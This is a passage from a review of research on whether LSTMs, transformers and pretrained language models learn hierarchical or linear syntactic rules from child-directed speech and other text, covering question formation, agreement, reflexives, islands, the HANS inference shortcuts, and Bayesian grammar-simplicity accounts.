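Both kinds of network chose the second question most often. The correct question, the fifth, was the second-rarest choice. These two questions differ only in their first word. To choose between them, a network has to connect the opening auxiliary with "try" at the other end, since "did" goes with "try" and "has" would need "tried". The networks mostly failed to do that, though they tended to leave the relative clause intact. The LSTMs chose the fifth or sixth question, the only two that follow from structure alone, 26% of the time and the transformers 27%, compared with the 33% expected from random choice.

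This test never gives the network the statement, so Yedetore and colleagues ran a second test in which the network had to turn a statement into a question. They extracted 10,870 training pairs from CHILDES, such as "you can spell your name" and "can you spell your name?" They trained some networks only on these pairs, and first trained others to predict the next word in the whole child-directed text. On held-out pairs of the same kind, all the networks almost always got the first word of the question right.

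On invented statements with a relative clause on the subject, both kinds of network followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. Training on the whole text first helped the LSTMs slightly and made the transformers worse. However, "move the first auxiliary" does not fully describe what the networks did, because their behaviour also depended on which auxiliaries the statement contained. With some combinations they usually chose the first auxiliary, with others they favoured a particular word wherever it stood, and with others they began the question with an auxiliary that was not in the statement. A rule that refers to individual words is neither linear nor hierarchical, and it cannot be seen in an average over all auxiliaries.

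Yedetore and colleagues take the results as support for a built-in preference for hierarchy. They reason that LSTMs and transformers are the best general-purpose learners of text available, so these networks would probably have found the hierarchical rule if child-directed speech contained clear evidence for it. That inference looks weaker now than it did in 2023, because Murty's group showed on artificial data that the same transformer can end up with either rule depending on how long it trains. Failure under one training regime is therefore less informative about the text than it seemed.

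The amount of text was also modest. Yedetore's group cite estimates that American children hear 10 to 33 million words by age three. The networks received no information about meaning either, though such information helped the networks in Yedetore and Kim's later work. Fitz and Chang (2017) gave their network a structured representation of each sentence's meaning. It learned to produce complex questions without any examples of them, and while learning it made errors similar to children's, including doubled auxiliaries.

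### Child-directed text against Wikipedia

Adults talk to small children in short, repetitive sentences, and many researchers have assumed that this makes the language easier to learn. In 2021 Huebner and colleagues reported that a transformer trained on 5 million words of child-directed speech had syntactic abilities similar to those of one trained on 30 billion words of ordinary text. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, tested the idea more widely. They trained eight-layer transformers on CHILDES and on samples of Wikipedia with the same number of words. These are the scores of the models that predict the next word, averaged over three seeds:

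| Minimal pairs | Trained on CHILDES | Trained on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, English | 61% | 61% |
| Zorro, English | 76% | 69% |
| Subject-verb agreement, English | 60% | 71% |
| Subject-verb agreement, French | 64% | 80% |
| Subject-verb agreement, German | 69% | 81% |

The models trained on CHILDES did clearly better only on Zorro, partly because of items that involve questions. About 40% of the English child-directed text consists of questions, so these models were trained on far more of them.

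The agreement scores could also be unfair to the CHILDES models because words like "surgeon" are rare in speech to children. Padovani and colleagues therefore built new sentence pairs from rare and common words that occur in both CHILDES and the Wikipedia text. Within each pair they kept the verb the same and changed the subject, as in "the farmer next to the guards arrives" and "the farmers next to the guards arrives". The model passes if it gives "arrives" a higher probability in the first sentence than in the second. Even with words chosen to represent CHILDES, the Wikipedia models scored higher, by 72% to 63% in English, 86% to 78% in French and 83% to 73% in German.

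Padovani's group suspect that repetition is the problem, because a model can get further by memorising when phrases recur. Their evidence is weak. Models whose preferences depended more on word frequency tended to be less accurate, but the correlation was only −0.34 and not statistically significant. These averages also combine seven types of sentence, so they don't show whether either model made verbs agree with the nearest noun.

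### Questions at 10 to 100 million words

Neither study covers the amount of language that a child hears between the ages of three and five. To fill this gap, Yang and colleagues built POSH-Bench, which consists of minimal pairs and training texts of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. About three quarters of the material in the three smaller texts is transcribed speech, including CHILDES, film subtitles and adult conversation, and the rest is simple written English. They trained transformers, LSTMs and 5-gram models on each text and on Wikipedia samples of the same size.

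For the three smaller sizes, the researchers also made a version without direct evidence. A program removed every question with a relative clause on the subject (about 0.22% of sentences), along with sentences that could reveal how words like "herself" work. They then checked 1,000 of the remaining candidates by hand and found no deciding question.

In each test pair for questions, the grammatical version moves the main clause's auxiliary to the front, and the ungrammatical version moves the first auxiliary. As before, a score of 100% corresponds to the hierarchical rule and 0% to the linear one.

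| Learner | Training text | 10 million | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Child-scale | 55.0% | 53.3% | 54.1% | 51.9% |
| Transformer | Without direct evidence | 55.7% | 54.7% | 53.8% | |
| Transformer | Wikipedia | 61.0% | 59.2% | 58.7% | 60.4% |
| LSTM | Child-scale | 53.5% | 50.3% | 48.2% | 45.1% |
| LSTM | Without direct evidence | 53.4% | 50.6% | 45.8% | |
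| LSTM | Wikipedia | 56.2% | 55.5% | 53.9% | 53.8% |
| 5-gram | Child-scale | 51.5% | 52.7% | 50.1% | 57.5% |
| 5-gram | Without direct evidence | 60.7% | 56.8% | 56.9% | |
| 5-gram | Wikipedia | 57.5% | 58.3% | 57.7% | 47.0% |

Yang and colleagues report that transformers trained on only 10 million words scored above chance, including on questions, but their score there was just 55.7%, far below what a model that knew the rule would get. At 100 million words, the transformers' score on questions was no longer distinguishable from guessing, and the LSTMs had moved slightly towards the linear rule.

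Scale may not be the only cause of the drop. The 100-million-word text is mostly written language, including 22 million words of AI-generated children's stories, and the transformer trained on 10 million words was smaller than the other models. Still, nothing in the table suggests that training on more of the same kind of text would lead to the hierarchical rule.

Much larger models do prefer the right questions. GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, scored 78.7%. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, scored at least 96.8% on each type of question and over 90% on every part of the benchmark. It was prompted to say which sentence was grammatical, whereas the other scores come from comparing probabilities.

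Removing the direct evidence barely changed the neural networks' performance on questions. At the natural rate, the 10-million-word text contains roughly 3,000 sentences of the kind the program removed, including some it flagged by mistake. Mulligan's GRUs had improved after as few as five deciding examples, but they were learning to turn statements into questions and little else. In running text, the same evidence is scattered among more than a million other sentences. A simpler reason is that these networks had learned so little about questions that removing the evidence could hardly make them worse.

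### Short word sequences in the test pairs

At 100 million words, the 5-gram model beat the transformer on questions by 57.5% to 51.9%. It sees only the four words before each prediction, so it can't connect the opening auxiliary with the main verb. Kam's experiments suggest looking for shorter sequences that give the answer away, and the scores for each type of relative clause support this:

| Learner, 100 million words of child-scale text | "Will the man who did read the book leave?" | "Will the man who the boy did see leave?" | "Can the man the boy did see explain?" |
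|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 57.7% | 47.9% | 50.0% |
| LSTM | 50.3% | 41.5% | 43.6% |
| 5-gram | 47.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |

The ungrammatical partner of the middle question is "Did the man who the boy see will leave?" It contains two awkward sequences, "the boy see" and "see will". The grammatical question contains only one, "see leave". Short sequences therefore favour the grammatical version, as they do for the question on the right.

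For the question on the left, the ungrammatical version is "Did the man who read the book will leave?" Every short stretch sounds normal, including "who read the book" and "the book will leave", while the grammatical question contains the awkward "the book leave". Short word sequences therefore make the wrong answer look more likely, and the 5-gram model scores slightly below chance. The contrast is weaker with verbs other than "read", because "the man who help the girl" is also odd.

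So the 5-gram model's average seems to reflect how the test sentences were built more than any knowledge of questions. Its scores split the same way on all three smaller Wikipedia texts, but on the smaller child-scale texts with direct evidence they are all close to 50%. At 10 million words, adding or removing a few sentences in a thousand changed the result by nine points. That should not happen with a stable measure, so these scores probably depend on a small number of word sequences.

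The transformer shows the opposite pattern, doing best on the type where short sequences are misleading. This is modest evidence that it uses something other than short sequences. Yang and colleagues point out that children also find object relative clauses, the type in the middle and right columns, harder than subject relative clauses.

### Islands and reflexives

Transformers learned much more about some other constructions in the benchmark, such as islands and binding. An island is a part of a sentence that a question word cannot be moved out of. "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is fine, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not, because "who" has been moved out of the "after" phrase, which is an island. Binding concerns reflexives such as "herself", which must refer to the subject of their own clause.

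| Grammatical sentence | Ungrammatical sentence | Transformer, 10 million | Transformer, 100 million | 5-gram, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | 69.8% | 94.3% | 80.4% |
| What did the girl see that he likes? | What did the girl see whether he likes? | 90.7% | 84.9% | 75.0% |
| What did Ruth who helped the girl like? | What did Ruth who helped like the girl? | 43.3% | 65.4% | 36.2% |
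| The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. | 59.4% | 91.1% | 37.0% |
| The boy said the girl's dad likes himself. | The boy said the girl's dad likes herself. | 47.4% | 55.1% | 49.8% |

The high island scores need careful interpretation because the 5-gram model also does well on the first two rows, so short sequences must help there. In the second row, for example, the sentences differ only in "that" and "whether", and "that" is much more common. The third row is a better test because short sequences favour the wrong answer. The transformer scored only 65.4% on it.

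The transformers' binding score, averaged over both kinds of sentence, rose from 53.4% to 73.1%. This rise does not establish progress towards a structural rule, because a linear rule would produce much the same scores. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the nearest noun before the reflexive is the right one, so a network that always used the nearest noun would do very well on this kind of sentence.

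Half of the templates behind the last row also put the right noun nearest to the reflexive. The other half produce sentences like "The girl said that the boy who helped the queen likes himself", where the nearest noun is "queen". If the templates contribute equally, the nearest-noun rule would score about 50% on this part, close to the transformer's 55.1%. GPT-2 shows the same gap, with 95.6% and 59.4%. Petty and Frank's small transformers also linked reflexives to the nearest noun.

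GPT-5.4 scored 99.4% on the harder part, so it must have learned more than this. Children reach high accuracy with much less text. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which children's accuracy on reflexives rose from 57.5% at around age four to 89.4% at age six.

The remaining construction is "wanna". "When do you wanna laugh?" is grammatical but "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not. Transformers scored 92.1% on this construction when trained on 100 million words of child-scale text, but only 65.7% when trained on Wikipedia, where "wanna" hardly ever occurs.

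### Three added biases

Yang and colleagues also tried to give a small transformer a better starting point, using the 10-million-word text without direct evidence. They compared three additions, with three seeds each:

- They trained the network briefly on the language of crossing brackets that had worked best for Hu and colleagues.
- They trained its attention to match distances in each sentence's syntax tree, so that words close together in the tree would attend more to each other. A parser supplied the trees.
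- They made it favour recent words at first and relaxed this over time, to imitate a child's growing working memory.

The recency bias adds a penalty to the attention scores before they become weights:

$$\text{weights}_i = \text{softmax}(q_i K^{\top} + r^t b_i)$$

Here $q_i K^{\top}$ contains the ordinary relevance scores for word $i$, and $b_i$ contains a penalty of 0 for the word itself, −1 for the word before it, −2 for the one before that, and so on. With $r = 0.6$, the penalty shrinks by 40% after each pass $t$ through the data and is close to zero after ten passes.

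Tree-guided attention gave the best results on BLiMP and two other broad sets of minimal pairs, followed by the recency bias. The differences were much smaller on POSH-Bench, where tree-guided attention helped with questions and reflexives, and brackets combined with the recency bias helped with islands. None of the three helped with every phenomenon, although a general preference for hierarchy should.

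The experiment tested only one version of each idea, with fixed settings. The tree-guided network learned only to attend according to the tree, whereas McCoy's tree-based network computed along it. The experiment therefore does not show whether a stronger structural bias would do better on child-scale text.

### Does child-directed text help?

Yang and colleagues state that models learn these constructions better from their child-scale text than from Wikipedia, which seems to contradict Padovani and colleagues. They suggest that the difference may come from their more varied text, the choice of constructions, or the vocabulary of the test sentences.

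Their own scores remove much of the conflict. At every size, both transformers and LSTMs did better on questions when trained on Wikipedia than on the child-scale text with direct evidence. On reflexives, the LSTMs did about five points better with Wikipedia at 10 and 30 million words, but both kinds of network did clearly better with the child-scale text at 100 million. On islands, the transformers' scores with the two texts differed by at most four points. The child-scale text has its largest and most consistent advantage on "wanna", which is rare in Wikipedia, and this raises its average.

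Wikipedia was the better training text in both studies for agreement and yes/no questions, the constructions that most directly set a linear rule against a hierarchical one. Its longer sentences probably contain more cases where related words are far apart, which may explain the difference. That would fit Qin's finding that centre-embedded sentences make networks more likely to learn the hierarchical rule, though neither study tests this explanation. Child-directed text may be more useful as a first stage of training, since Mueller and Linzen found in 2023 that starting with simpler language helped networks that then learned to form questions and passives.

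The comparison also does not quite isolate speech to children from speech to adults, because CHILDES supplies only 4 million of the 10 million words in Yang's smallest text and 9 million of the 100 million in the largest. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* They disrupted the syntax of the training text and measured how much worse the models learned verb meanings. The disruption did less harm to models trained on speech, whether to children or between adults, than to models trained on written text.

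## Fine-tuning and prompting pretrained models

Researchers can also run these tests on a network that has been pretrained, meaning that it has already learned from a large amount of ordinary text. They then fine-tune the network, or train it further, on a task whose examples fit both the linear and the hierarchical rule. With a large language model, they can instead put a few such examples in the prompt. In both cases, any bias the network shows on new sentences may have come from the pretraining text.

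### Questions and passives in two languages

*Coloring the Blank Slate* (Mueller, Frank and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned T5 and BART, two transformers pretrained on English text, and their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART. T5 is pretrained to fill in missing stretches of text, and BART to restore damaged passages in full.

The fine-tuning data follow the design of McCoy's question data, with 100,000 examples for each task. For passives, the linear rule moves the second noun, rather than the object, to the front. For comparison, the researchers trained one-layer LSTMs and transformers from scratch on the same examples. All the networks got at least 93% of the ordinary test right. The table shows how often they put the right auxiliary or noun at the front of sentences in the generalisation set.

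| Network | Questions, English | Questions, German | Passives, English | Passives, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, from scratch | 11% | 33% | 5% | 44% |
| Transformer, from scratch | 7% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| T5 | 87% | | 100% | |
| mT5 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BART | 96% | | 100% | |
| mBART | 59% | 82% | 80% | 98% |

When the networks trained from scratch were wrong, they nearly always gave the linear rule's answer. The pretrained networks mostly followed the hierarchical rule, though mBART's score on English questions varied during fine-tuning, sometimes exceeding 90%. T5 and mT5 also usually got the complete output right, except on German passives. The networks trained from scratch almost never did.

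The pretrained networks are also much larger and deeper than the ones trained from scratch. To test whether this explains the difference, Mueller and colleagues trained the same architectures from random weights for up to 500 passes through the data. The best scores at any point in training were 50% on questions and between 25% and 50% on passives, so size alone does not explain the difference. These networks did not consistently follow the linear rule either, and the researchers suspect that 100,000 examples are too few for them to learn any stable rule.

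Another possibility is that the pretraining text contained examples that showed the correct rule. The researchers searched 118.3 million English sentences from mT5's pretraining text for statements next to their matching questions. They found 13 such pairs with two auxiliaries, and the linear rule gave the right question for all of them. From the frequency of these pairs and of relative clauses on subjects, they estimated that mT5 had been trained on about two pairs that contradict the linear rule.

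However, a question like Chomsky's "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?" is direct evidence even without its matching statement, and the search did not count such questions. The researchers estimate that mT5's pretraining data included about 3.8 billion English sentences. If only one in a million were a question of this kind, the data would have contained nearly 4,000 of them. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining can supply a bias towards the hierarchical rule, but not that the bias came from indirect evidence.

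Another experiment tested how mT5 forms passives. The model was fine-tuned on English passives and on copying German sentences, then had to produce German passives. These also require different case endings and a main verb at the end. mT5 moved the right phrase to the front but otherwise followed the English steps, even inserting the English words "was" and "by". It seems to have learned a series of operations on phrases rather than a general correspondence between active and passive sentences.

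### Depth, amount and kind of text

In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) investigated which features of the network and its pretraining text produce a bias towards hierarchical generalisation. They first fine-tuned published versions of T5 that differ in size and shape, all pretrained on about 34 billion words of web text.

Mueller and Linzen found that depth mattered most for accuracy. They fitted lines to accuracy on complete outputs against the number of parameters, with both on the same scale. The slope was 0.70 when the extra parameters came from more layers, 0.25 when they came from wider layers, and 0.13 when they came from longer word vectors. A version with only four layers each in the encoder and decoder had more parameters than a 12-layer version with short vectors, but it did no better on questions and clearly worse on passives. Mueller and Linzen suggest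 that each layer may combine the phrases built by the layer below, but they did not test this.

They then pretrained their own versions of T5 on either 5 million words of child-directed speech from CHILDES or 10 million words of Wikipedia, which contain a similar number of sentences. The table gives first-word accuracy on questions, averaged over five fine-tuning seeds.

| Layers in encoder and in decoder | Pretrained on CHILDES | Pretrained on Wikipedia |
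|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 8% |
| 4 | 58% | 35% |
| 8 | 73% | 46% |
| 16 | 70% | 48% |

For models with eight layers, they also varied the kind of text and its amount, the latter in steps of roughly a factor of ten. The score was well above 50% after 5 million words of CHILDES. It took 100 million words to pass 50% with web text or Simple Wikipedia (an edition with simpler sentences and a smaller vocabulary), and a billion with ordinary Wikipedia. Passives were much easier, with scores of at least 98% after 5 million words of CHILDES or 100 million of Wikipedia or web text.

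Mixing the texts did not help. Adding CHILDES to 100 million words of Wikipedia lowered the question score from 27% to 20%, and adding it to the same amount of web text lowered the score from 67% to 60%. Mueller and Linzen suggest training on the simpler language before the other text.

The advantage of CHILDES is less certain than it appears from these figures. The researchers chose the length of pretraining that gave the best results on these tasks with CHILDES, then used the same length for Wikipedia in the first comparison. They also pretrained each network only once, so the results from different fine-tuning seeds don't measure how much scores vary between pretraining runs. The eight-layer design scored 46% after 10 million words of Wikipedia but only 27% after 100 million, which is hard to explain by the amount of text.

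The CHILDES result also seems to conflict with that of Yedetore and Linzen, whose networks favoured the linear rule even after training on child-directed text. Those networks learned to form questions from CHILDES alone, whereas Mueller and Linzen's fine-tuning data include tens of thousands of artificial sentences to copy, some with an auxiliary that agrees with its subject across a relative clause. Pretraining may have made the network better at using this indirect evidence. The two studies also used different architectures and training objectives, and neither shows which difference matters.

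### Representing a feature and preferring it

Pretraining could help by teaching a network to represent a structural feature, such as which verb belongs to the main clause, or to rely on that feature when a simpler one works equally well. McCoy's LSTMs represented such a feature without relying on it, since they encoded the main clause's auxiliary but moved the other one.

Warstadt and Bowman (2020), in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, tested whether BERT prefers linear or hierarchical generalisations. They fine-tuned it to sort sentences into two classes, using 20 seeds for each of four tasks. A test pair counted as correct only if BERT classified both sentences correctly, so guessing would score 25%.

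| Task | Training sentence | Change in the test sentences | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the question grammatical? | Has the man who is going seen the cat? | The relative clause describes the object, as in "the cat who is going". | over 99% |
| Is the reflexive grammatical? | The boy that loves himself talks to ladies. | The reflexive is in the main clause, as in "talks to himself". | over 92% |
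| Is the embedded verb in the past tense? | The critic who sang arias praised a lady. | The embedded verb comes second, as in "praised a lady who sang arias". | over 99% |
| Is "any" grammatical? | Kids who saw the cats won't get any dogs. | The negation is in the relative clause, as in "who won't see any cats". | about 0% |

BERT may have already known from pretraining which questions and reflexives are grammatical, and so not needed to work out a rule from the fine-tuning examples. The tense task avoids this problem because its classes are arbitrary. In its training sentences, the embedded verb always comes first, so BERT could have learned to check the first verb. It checked the embedded verb instead. But in sentences like those in the table, a linear rule that checks the verb right after "who" would also work. Warstadt and Bowman acknowledge that no test of this design can rule out every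 such alternative.

The failure with "any" is also hard to interpret. The word needs a negation in the right structural position, but six of the 20 classifiers grouped the sentences by whether "any" came near the end. In these sentences, an "any" near the end is also in the main clause, so either a linear or a structural rule would explain the grouping.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured representation and preference separately. They pretrained 12 networks of the RoBERTa design, a close relative of BERT, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public RoBERTa model, pretrained on about 30 billion words. Each of their 20 ambiguous tasks pairs a linguistic feature with a surface feature. In this one, the linguistic feature is a main verb ending in "-ing" and the surface feature is the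 word "the":

| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | yes | yes |
| Ambiguous training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | no | no |
| Deciding example | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase. | yes | no |
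| Deciding example | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying the vase. | no | yes |

The researchers first fine-tuned each network on one feature at a time, with no other cues available. Most networks did this almost perfectly, even after little pretraining, although two of the four linguistic features required pretraining on about 100 million words. The networks could therefore represent most of the features.

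On the ambiguous tasks, a network scores 1 if it always follows the linguistic feature, −1 if it always follows the surface feature and 0 if it favours neither. All 12 new networks mostly followed the surface feature. Only the public model often followed the linguistic feature, but it frequently followed the surface feature too.

Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training examples with deciding ones:

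| Words of pretraining text | When the linguistic feature began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | not reliably, even with 100 deciding examples |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 30 and 100 deciding examples |
| 1 billion | between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | already in many runs with none |

A network that relies on the word "the" gets the examples that distinguish this feature from the form of the main verb wrong, which raises its training loss. If it already represents the verb's form, it presumably needs only a small adjustment to switch to it. More pretraining made this switch easier, so two networks that both choose the surface feature can still differ in how strongly they prefer it.

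The result doesn't give a precise threshold for hierarchical rules, partly because some of the linguistic features, such as whether a sentence contains an adjective, don't require a syntax tree. The surface feature also mattered, since the networks tended strongly to sort sentences by capital letters but only weakly by length. The public model had also learned from a wider mix of text, so the amount of text may not be the only reason for its stronger preference.

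The gap between representing syntax and using it also appears in later models. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared 32 models and concluded that the results of probing them for syntax do not explain their scores on syntactic tests.

### Shortcuts in judging what a sentence implies

In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence implies another. The usual English training set, MNLI, contains about 393,000 sentence pairs. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) proposed that models trained on MNLI learn three shortcut heuristics, and introduced HANS, a test of 30,000 pairs, half of which these heuristics get wrong.

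| Heuristic | Assumption | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | A sentence implies any sentence made from its words. | "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor". |
| Subsequence | A sentence implies any unbroken stretch of its words. | "The doctor near the actor danced" implies "The actor danced". |
| Constituent | A sentence implies any complete clause or phrase in its syntax tree. | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "The artist slept". |

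Not all of these heuristics are linear rules. The first ignores word order, and the third requires some knowledge of the syntax tree. A model that uses syntactic structure can therefore still fail HANS if it draws the wrong conclusion from that structure.

The training data favour the heuristics. MNLI has 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, only the first sentence contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could handle them with another shortcut. For the constituent heuristic, 1,004 examples support it and 58 contradict it.

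McCoy and colleagues tested BERT and three models without pretraining, one of which received syntax trees. All did well on MNLI and on the HANS pairs where the heuristics are right. On the other pairs, where guessing would score 50%, most scores were below 10%. BERT was wrong on every pair like "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Yet the same version of BERT does well on subject-verb agreement, which requires it to distinguish subjects from objects. Fine-tuning on MNLI had apparently not taught it to use that distinction for inference.

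Online participants also found HANS difficult, but they didn't favour "yes" as the models did. They scored 75% on pairs where the first sentence implied the second and 77% on pairs where it didn't. Three linguists averaged 97%.

Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI fixed most of the errors, but some of the improvement depended on which sentence types the examples covered. When none of the added passive sentences implied the sentence it was paired with, BERT scored 0% on passives that did, probably because it had replaced one shortcut with another.

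### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The pretrained weights were identical each time. Only the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the examples differed. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI examples, but they varied widely on the HANS pairs that contradict the word-overlap heuristic:

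| Pair without an implication | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer / The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists / The artists saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised / The author saw the judge | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge / The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 45% | 72% |
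| The student was stopped by the doctor / The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Results varied less on the other two heuristics, because nearly all the copies did badly. No copy averaged above 14% accuracy on pairs that contradict the subsequence heuristic, or above 24% on pairs that contradict the constituent heuristic.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can end in many different sets of weights that fit MNLI equally well, and that BERT's biases are too weak to favour one of them. Later work by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. They found that the fine-tuned copies that succeed on word-overlap pairs and those that fail lie in separate basins of the loss. Moving gradually from one group's weights to the other's would pass through weights that fit the data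 less well, so more fine-tuning of the same kind would probably not turn one into the other.

These copies varied far more than Warstadt and Bowman's 20 classifiers, which all scored above 99% on questions. Pretraining can therefore give BERT a consistent bias on one task but not on another, where the outcome depends largely on chance.

### Eight examples in a prompt

Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, prompted ten large language models with eight ambiguous examples of question formation or tense change. Without changing the models' weights, they tested each model on 100 sentences from each task's generalisation set.

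Eight models learned the tasks well enough to pass the ordinary test. GPT-3 and one version of GPT-3.5 did not, so their errors are weak evidence about either rule. Of the eight, GPT-4 and code-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model trained on text and program code, followed the hierarchical rule most reliably. On the tense task, every model made the verb agree with the subject more often than not, and in most errors the verb agreed with the nearest noun.

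The errors on questions had a different cause. Models tended to move the affirmative auxiliary to the front, wherever it stood in the sentence. They would turn "The unicorn that has entertained the newts hasn't observed the yak" into "Has the unicorn that has entertained the newts observed the yak?" This rule is neither linear nor hierarchical. Each test sentence has one negative and one affirmative auxiliary, and the main auxiliary is affirmative in about half of them, so a model that always followed the rule would score about 50%. The examples in the prompt didn't encourage the rule, since half of their auxiliaries were negative. Mueller and colleagues think it comes from pretraining, because questions more often begin with affirmative auxiliaries.

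Training on code seemed to help. CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 further trained on code, did better than a Llama 2 model twice its size on questions and about as well on tense. Code-davinci-002 outperformed the other GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. Code contains nested structures and links between distant parts, which might encourage hierarchical generalisation. But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of code, since CodeLlama was also trained on instructions and OpenAI had not published full details of its models. The same caution applies to the finding that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained further with human feedback, generalised worse than related models.

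The researchers also added written reasoning to the examples. One version described each sentence's subject, verb phrase and other parts in words, and another stored them as variables in a short Python program. For questions, the reasoning tended to improve scores on the ordinary test but not on generalisation. For tense, verbal reasoning lowered both scores, while code lowered only generalisation. GPT-4 and code-davinci-002 were partial exceptions, since reasoning in code seemed to help them, and both reached about 97%.

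That success did not always depend on the names of the variables. When the researchers replaced names such as "main_subject" with nonsense words, code-davinci-002 fell from 97% to 76%, but GPT-4 fell only to 96%. Across all the models, the ones that identified the parts of a sentence more accurately also generalised better (a correlation of 0.71), but this correlation doesn't establish that the written analysis caused the better answers.

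### Later models on HANS

The same study tested the models on HANS after eight examples from MNLI. The table shows accuracy on pairs in which the first sentence does not imply the second, first for direct answers and then for answers after verbal reasoning.

| Model | Word overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94%, 92% | 48%, 46% | 49%, 35% |
| code-davinci-002 | 99%, 94% | 70%, 48% | 74%, 35% |
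| text-davinci-003 | 99%, 99% | 50%, 34% | 61%, 11% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 97%, 94% | 57%, 57% | 27%, 13% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 99%, 91% | 78%, 51% | 27%, 11% |
| CodeLlama, 34 billion | 96%, 100% | 56%, 89% | 55%, 47% |

These models largely avoided the word-overlap heuristic that BERT relied on, but not the other two heuristics. Training on code gave no consistent advantage here, and verbal reasoning often made the models rely on the heuristics more. CodeLlama improved on subsequence pairs with no implication, but its accuracy on the corresponding pairs with an implication fell from 95% to 50%, so part of the improvement came from answering "no" more often.

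The harm may come from the kind of reasoning in the prompt. The demonstrations list subjects, verbs and objects and then give an answer, without working out who did what to whom. Results from these prompts are a poor guide to how models trained to generate their own reasoning would perform.

More recent results are sparse. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% on HANS for Gemma 3 1B, a small model Google released in 2025. Amplifying attention heads that help link question words to their place in a sentence raised the score to 54.9%. A model would score 50% by always answering "yes" or by guessing, so an overall score cannot show whether Gemma uses the heuristics. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) avoids this problem for its own models by reporting separate scores for the two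 answers.

There is no known repeat of the eight-example question and tense tests on the leading models of 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. GPT-5.4's high scores on questions in POSH-Bench show that it can recognise the grammatical form, but they do not show which rule it would infer from ambiguous examples.

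## Formal accounts of which rule a learner should prefer

Transformers trained from scratch on ambiguous sentences often learn the hierarchical rule, although their architecture has no built-in notion of phrases. One proposed explanation is that the hierarchical rule is part of the simplest description of the training data.

A language model has to predict every word, so the relevant measure is the length of a grammar for whole sentences. A grammar with phrases can be shorter by this measure, although "agree with the most recent noun" is the shorter rule for choosing a single verb form, since a learner can apply it without working out which words form the subject. A noun phrase such as "the zebra by the yak" can be a subject or an object, and it can also appear inside a relative clause. A grammar with phrases describes it once and reuses the description in all these places. A grammar that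 builds sentences word by word has to repeat the description for each place, because a verb comes next after a subject, while the sentence may end after an object.

*The learnability of abstract syntactic principles* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier, 2011) applies this idea quantitatively to language learning. According to Ahuja and colleagues, the study shows that an ideal learner given child-directed speech would find a hierarchical grammar simpler than a linear one and an equally good fit. The learner must be able to represent phrase structure but need not assume from the start that language has it. This is a reply to the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument because the evidence for hierarchy comes from the whole body of speech rather than from the rare questions that would distinguish the two grammars.

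### Scoring a grammar

Ahuja and colleagues used the same method to explain how transformers behave on their simple agreement task, which consists of single present-tense sentences. They wrote two grammars by hand. The first is a context-free grammar in which verbs agree with their subjects. Its rules split a category such as "noun phrase" into two smaller categories or replace it with a word. The second is a regular grammar in which verbs agree with the nearest noun. Its rules build a sentence from left to right, each producing one word and, unless the sentence ends there, a category that stands for the rest of the sentence.

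The grammars generate sentence types rather than sentences. "The walrus sings", for example, has the type "determiner, singular noun, intransitive verb". Each grammar generates 180 types, 120 of which they share. The shared types are the ambiguous training data, and the 60 unique to each grammar serve as test sentences for its rule.

A grammar $G$ is a good explanation of the data $D$ if it is simple and also makes the data probable. Bayes' rule combines the two requirements:

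$$\log p(G \mid D) = \log p(G) + \log p(D \mid G) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the prior, which is higher for simpler grammars. Its logarithm is a sum over all the choices needed to write the grammar down:

$$\log p(G) = \log p(n) + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \Big( \log p(r_k) + \log p(\theta_k) + \sum_{i=1}^{r_k} \log p(x_{ki}) \Big)$$

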